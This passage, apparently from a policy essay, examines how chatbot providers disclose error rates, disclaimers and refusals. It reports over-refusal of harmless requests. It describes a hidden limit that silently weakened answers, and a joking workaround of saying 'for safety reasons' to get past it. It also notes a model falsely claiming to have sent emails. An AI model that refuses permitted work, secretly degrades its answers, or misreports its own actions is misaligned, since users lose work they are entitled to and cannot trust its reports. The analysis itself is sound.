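The back pain figures come from *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, which tested models including ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Those two models included a disclaimer in every text answer but in none of their answers about images. The hip X-ray figures come from *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, which tested older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

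These studies used different questions, prompts and models, so they do not show that disclaimers have returned. The prompt alone can greatly change how often they appear. In *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations*, a study of questions about Kawasaki disease, GPT-4o included cautionary statements in 1.3% of answers with one type of prompt and around 70% with another. Sharma and colleagues provide better evidence of a trend because they compared several generations of models in one study, but their figure of about 1% does not describe every medical conversation.

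More disclaimers would not necessarily make users safer. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* found almost no correlation between how often DeepSeek R1 included a disclaimer and how often its answers were potentially harmful, so a patient could not have used the disclaimer to identify dangerous advice. If the invented assistant added a warning to every answer, 93% of the warnings would be on correct answers.

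### Limits of the experiments

Most of these experiments were short, and some used paid participants, who may behave differently from people with a real illness or tax bill. Bo and colleagues' participants typically finished in under ten minutes and earned $1.28 plus a bonus of up to $0.26. The reminder advised them to consult outside sources, but the researchers asked them not to, so the experiment tested only whether a reminder makes people think harder. Yu and colleagues, and Denecke and Gabarron, mostly measured what people said they would do.

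The models in these studies are also out of date. Ibrahim and colleagues and Bo and colleagues used GPT-4o, and Spearing and colleagues used GPT-3.5. Studies of old models can still show how people react to a banner, but people may be less alert with newer models that make fewer errors.

### Do general notices protect users or providers?

Critics can argue that a general notice mainly protects the company. It costs almost nothing, leaves the checking to the user and can help in court, as it did in *Walters v. OpenAI*. The experiments by Kıyak, Spearing and Ibrahim and their colleagues support this view, because people saw the warnings and their reliance barely changed. Ibrahim and colleagues worry that warnings may offer a "false sense of protection". Blanchard and colleagues add that a company may undo its warning by marketing the same product as reliable. But the legal protection is also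 limited, as the Air Canada case shows, so even a company that cares only about liability needs to do more.

The case for keeping the notice is that users have a right to know that answers can be wrong, whether or not this changes what they do. Some may not know already. Blanchard and colleagues cite research showing that people who understand AI least are the most receptive to it, partly because it seems magical to them. The best experimental evidence for keeping the notice is that the reminder worked on Bo and colleagues' logic questions. Yu and colleagues' results also offer some support, although their study tested a warning and source labels together.

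An experiment could also miss a small benefit that would be worthwhile for a large service. Suppose a service gives a million answers a day, 7% of them wrong, and a notice raises the share of answers that users check from 50% to 51%. Users would check 10,000 more answers a day and could catch up to 700 more errors. To detect that rise in checking, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group.

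The notice would also make users check 9,300 right answers a day. If each check took a minute, users would spend about 14 minutes for every error they caught. That time is well spent on drug doses but not on film trivia, which is a reason to put stronger warnings on sensitive answers than on others.

These arguments are compatible, since a notice can protect the company and still be the least that users deserve. The provider should keep the notice, but it should not set error limits on the assumption that the notice alone will lead users to catch more errors.

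## What a provider should disclose, where and in what form

A notice that answers may be wrong leaves out how often they are wrong and on which subjects. The large AI companies publish some figures on this, but mostly in technical documents that few users will open.

### What the main services publish now

ChatGPT users see the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info" under the chat box, according to Inside Telecom's *How to Correct ChatGPT When It's Wrong*. Mistral's similar notice for Le Chat ends with a "Learn more" link to the terms of service, which contain a longer warning but no error rate. Mistral AI promised to put the new notice on its website within a day of AGCM's approval and in its app within a week, so rewording a notice evidently takes little time.

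The terms of OpenAI and Anthropic make users responsible for checking answers. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, require people to evaluate an answer's accuracy before using or sharing it. They also forbid using answers about a person to make important decisions about that person, such as whether to offer a job or a loan. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) include a more helpful warning, that an answer may seem accurate only because it is detailed or specific. But they also tell users not to rely on any answer without confirming it independently, which, taken literally, means checking every date in every answer. Error rates by subject would help users decide what to check, but neither company's terms include them.

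Microsoft's terms for its Copilot chatbot describe it as "for entertainment purposes only". ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms* reports that the company has confirmed the wording needs updating. A warning that broad does not help users tell a good answer from a bad one.

The help pages are more practical. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* lists common errors, such as wrong dates, invented studies and overconfident answers to ambiguous questions. It advises people to treat ChatGPT as a "first draft, not a final source" and to open the pages it cites. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What’s going on?* gives similar advice about sources. Another article, listed under Anthropic's *Troubleshooting*, is about Claude falsely claiming to have sent emails. Neither company's page on wrong answers gives an error rate.

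Users have to look in the system cards for rates. In late November 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed its system cards under titles such as "Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card: GPT-6.1 Terra", but gave no rates. A ChatGPT user who wanted a rate would have to know which model had answered, open the right card, find the section on hallucinations and read a chart. For Astra, that section covers only conversations that users flagged for errors. OpenAI also published a short safety overview of Astra for the public, but none of its seven points is about factual errors.

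OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) put test results for several models on one page to make them easier to find, and OpenAI promised to update them after launch. eWeek reported in May 2025 that the hub's hallucination rates ranged from 41% to 86% on SimpleQA and from 13% to 52% on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. OpenAI had tested the models without web access, so these rates were a poor guide to how often ChatGPT hallucinated with search on.

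The hub did not make the denominator clear either. OpenAI described SimpleQA as measuring accuracy "for attempted answers". If the accuracy and hallucination rates had both been shares of attempted answers, they would have added up to 100% for each model. The model with the lowest accuracy, 9%, would then have had a hallucination rate of 91%, but the highest hallucination rate on the page was 86%. At least one of the two rates must therefore have included unanswered questions in its denominator.

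| Where OpenAI publishes it | Factual error rate | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window, terms and help page | None | None |
| Safety overview for GPT-6 Astra | None | Comparison with an older model, without figures |
| System cards, 2025 | Typical ChatGPT prompts and benchmarks | Tests with harmless requests |
| System cards for ChatGPT's main models, August and September 2026 | Difficult or user-flagged prompts | Chart for Astra comparing safety with helpfulness |
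| Evaluations hub, May 2025 | Two benchmarks, without search | Tests with harmless requests |

Someone who only uses the app would see nothing below the first row. Anthropic similarly publishes over-refusal rates in its system cards but not in its terms or its help page on wrong answers.

### The case for publishing rates

Comparable error rates could help users choose between chatbots, whereas the near-identical warnings in Italy do not. The rates would have to cover individual subjects as well as the whole service. Suppose the invented assistant gets 16% of its health answers and 6% of its other answers wrong, and a tenth of its answers are about health, which gives the overall rate of 7.0%. A rival gets 20% of its health answers and 6.5% of its other answers wrong, but only 1% of its answers are about health, so its overall rate is 6.6%. The rival has the lower overall rate even though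 it is worse at both kinds of question.

Outsiders can also test a published rate. If the invented provider announced that 7% of its answers contained errors, and a newspaper found errors in 15% of 500 answers to everyday questions, the provider would have to explain the difference. The newspaper might have asked harder questions, but the provider could show that only by describing its own sample. A claim that errors have fallen by 60% is harder to test, because an outsider would need the old model, the new one and the same prompts. Regulators can also act on published rates, as the Texas attorney general did with those that Pieces advertised.

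A company that grades its own service still controls the result. When OpenAI launched its hub, Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* objected that OpenAI both ran the tests and chose which results to share. The hub's description partly supports this objection, since OpenAI called the results a "subset" and a "snapshot". An outside auditor could draw the sample and grade it under a confidentiality agreement, which would also avoid publishing private conversations.

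Publishing a rate would give a provider another reason to improve, because customers and journalists would notice if the rate rose. This works only if the provider commits in advance to publishing the same measurement on fixed dates. Otherwise, the provider could stop publishing the figure when it became embarrassing.

OpenAI's move from typical prompts in 2025 to difficult ones in 2026 shows why such a commitment matters. OpenAI explained that difficult prompts give "a sensitive research signal over time". That is a good reason, since a test that rarely catches an error is slow to show improvement, and nothing suggests that the company was hiding a bad result. But the public lost its best estimate of how often ChatGPT is wrong in ordinary use, and OpenAI could have published results for both kinds of prompt.

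### Objections to publishing rates

An average error rate can mislead people about the particular question they are asking. The invented assistant's average of 7.0% is less than half its error rate on health questions, and a question about a rare drug may be riskier still. Publishing rates by subject helps, but no table of subjects will be fine enough to cover every question. For a single answer, users need sources they can open and an indication of the model's confidence.

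Companies also define these rates differently, so their figures may not be comparable. A provider can prevent some confusion by stating what it counted and what it divided by. But if one company graded individual claims and the other graded whole answers, readers still can't tell from the rates which service is better. To compare the services, someone has to put the same questions to both and use the same graders, as the European broadcasters did for news.

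Published rates go out of date each time a model is updated, and sometimes the model's name doesn't change. After August 6, 2026, ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming tool Codex both offered a model called GPT-5.6 Sol, but Codex still used the July version. OpenAI distinguished the two by month in its system card. A date and a version number on every published rate would prevent most mix-ups, provided the app also shows which version is in use.

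Keeping the figures current costs money. At the $7.50 per claim that Niwa and colleagues paid, and assuming seven claims per answer, grading the invented assistant's 860 attempted answers and another 500 about health would cost about $71,000. A large provider could easily pay that every month, but a small one might have to rely on a model grader and have people check some of the grades.

The hardest objection to answer is that someone who reads that 93% of answers are right may stop checking them. Researchers have not tested an overall accuracy figure on chatbot users, so nobody knows how often this would happen. Wording that sounds less reassuring than "93% accurate" may help. For example, an error rate of 7.0% means that about 1 in 14 answers is wrong, so a person who gets ten answers a day has roughly an even chance of receiving at least one wrong answer each day, if errors are independent.

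Before showing the rate to everyone, the provider can test whether seeing it makes users check answers less often. As with a notice, it could show the rate to a random half of new users. If they check fewer health answers than the other half, the provider should change the display or remove the rate from it. It could still publish the rate elsewhere for auditors and buyers.

### Telling users about refusals and hidden limits

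A refusal rate helps people choose a service, but users also need to know when their own request triggers a safeguard. At launch, Claude Fable 5 had a hidden limit on help with building large AI models, and users were not told when their requests triggered it.

Mowshowitz quotes the list of methods for weakening answers in Anthropic's system card, which included modifying the prompt, applying steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal signals as it writes) and retraining a small part of the model. Anthropic had therefore disclosed the limit, but in a 319-page document. A user who knew about the limit might still be unable to tell whether it had affected a particular answer.

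Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The limit may have affected a much larger share of those organizations' own requests. If they made all of the affected requests and accounted for 0.1% of all traffic, the limit would have applied to about 30% of their requests. If they were heavy users and accounted for 1% of traffic, the share would have been about 3%.

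Anthropic soon replaced the hidden limit with a visible fallback. What a user can do next depends on how the service handles the request:

| What the service does | What the user knows | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses visibly | A rule blocked the request | Rephrase, appeal or try another service |
| Falls back visibly | A different model answered | Use the answer with more care, appeal or try another service |
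| Weakens the answer without notice | Nothing unusual | Rely on the weaker answer, or look for the fault elsewhere |

A visible fallback suits most people in a chat app, since they get an answer and know where it came from. A refusal can be better for a developer whose software depends on a particular model, because an answer from another model could introduce errors that are hard to trace. The hidden limit is the worst of the three for an honest user. A researcher whose program performs badly because of it could spend days looking for a mistake in their own work.

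Hidden limits also affect people who never trigger them. Mowshowitz argues that if users know a service may secretly weaken its answers, they will suspect it has done so whenever an answer looks odd. He would rather have a visible fallback in 0.3% of cases than a hidden limit in 0.03%. When fallbacks are visible, users who don't see one can trust that they got the model they chose.

The best argument for hiding a limit is that a visible one helps people get around it. An attacker who sees a notice knows the prompt failed and can keep rewording it until one succeeds. Mowshowitz quotes a user who wrote, probably joking, that Fable helped with their research as long as they said "for safety reasons" every six words. A provider can reduce this problem by naming only the general subject of the rule, such as biology, and not what triggered it, but can't remove it, because an attacker will always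 see whether the request worked. The provider may then have to block more harmless requests, as Anthropic warned it would.

Mowshowitz also points out that every AI company inhibits some answers in ways users cannot see, for example by training models to avoid sexual content. A provider could not announce every such effect because it may not know about them all, but it knows when it has switched on a special limit for a particular request and can announce that. A general clause in the terms is not enough, because users cannot tell from it whether a limit applies to them today. Microsoft, for example, reserves the right to limit Copilot's speed or performance "as we think necessary".

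A notice should also give users a way to object. When Anthropic made the limit visible, it asked users who thought a flag was mistaken to press thumbs-down on the fallback in its apps, run a feedback command in Claude Code or, for API requests, submit an appeal form. These reports help the company find over-refusals, although people can report only the ones they see.

### A specimen disclosure

The invented provider could disclose its results at three levels of detail. The first is a line under the chat box:

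> Answers can be wrong, especially about health. Check anything important. **See how often.**

This is barely longer than the notices in use now, but it names the weakest subject and links to error rates instead of terms of service. It leaves out the 7.0% average because someone reading a health answer might apply that figure to it. Clicking the link opens a short panel:

> **How often is this assistant wrong?**
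>
> In November 2026, about 1 in 14 answers contained an error. For health questions, about 1 in 6 did. The assistant gave no answer to about 1 in 10 requests that it should have answered, sometimes because it lacked the information and sometimes because a safety rule blocked a harmless question. You will see a notice whenever a safety rule blocks your request or sends it to another model. These figures are for answers with web search on and do not cover questions about uploaded documents. You can report a mistake by pressing thumbs-down and marking the sentence that is wrong.

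A second link leads to a technical note for buyers, journalists and auditors. It uses the counts from the earlier examples, with invented details where those examples had none:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Population | 1,000 random requests from the chat app, excluding business accounts and uploaded documents |
| Dates and version | November 2–29, 2026; version 3.1 |
| Unit | One answer, counted as wrong if any claim in it is false or unsupported. Answers averaged 7 claims, and 1.0% of claims were wrong |
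| Denominator | 60 wrong out of 860 attempted answers (7.0%) |
| All 950 requests that deserved an answer | 84.2% right, 6.3% wrong, 7.4% abstentions, 2.1% wrongly refused |
| Serious errors | 10 of the 60 could have harmed someone's health, finances or legal position |
| Grader | Two outside fact-checkers for each answer, with a third to settle disagreements |
| Interval | 5.5% to 8.9%, at 95% confidence |
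| Search setting | On, as it is by default; not tested with search off |
| Weakest topic | Health: 80 wrong out of 500 additional answers (16%, interval 13% to 19%) |
| Known refusals | 20 of 950 harmless requests, mostly about medicines and computer security. The assistant also answered 5 of 50 forbidden requests (10%, interval 4% to 21%) |
| Reporting an error | Thumbs-down button, or a web form for people without an account |

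If the provider doesn't state the population, a lawyer might assume that the 7.0% applies to summaries of uploaded contracts. Stating the dates and version keeps a reader in March from applying November's figure to a newer model. The provider should also keep a dated list of corrections. OpenAI does this in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, where the September 22 entry in the change log says that the company revised some health scores because it had misconfigured the test. But Forlini needed archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement to find out that Astra's hallucination rate had changed.

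The unit keeps readers from mistaking 7.0% for the share of statements that are false, which is 1.0%. The denominator keeps them from assuming that the other 93% of requests got right answers. The row below the denominator gives the correct figure, 84.2%, and its four shares add up to 100%, which accounts for every request. OpenAI used a similar layout when it compared o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini. The count of serious errors keeps readers from assuming that all 60 mistakes were as harmless as a misspelled street name or as dangerous as a wrong dose.

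The grader field shows that someone other than the provider graded the answers and that the grades can be disputed. If a model had done the grading, the note would also need to give the share of errors it missed and the share of correct answers it wrongly flagged. The interval keeps readers from treating small changes as real. If next month's rate were 6.5%, the provider could not claim an improvement from a sample of this size.

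A provider should state whether search was on during testing, because someone who turns it off may get many more errors, as OpenAI found with GPT-5.2. It should also report the result for the weakest topic, so that people don't apply the average to a question about a drug dose.

A nurse whose question about medicines is blocked can see from the list of known refusals that the filter may be at fault rather than the question. The list also keeps readers from taking a low over-refusal rate as proof that the filter works well, since the assistant answered one in ten forbidden requests. Publishing that figure gives attackers little help, but the five prompts that succeeded would help them a great deal, so the provider should share those only with its auditor.

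The web form is for people who find a false statement about themselves in an answer that someone else received. The provider should not present the number of reports as an error rate, because people report only the mistakes they notice. It should also tell people whether it has fixed the mistakes they reported, since pressing thumbs-down does not correct the answer for the next person who asks.
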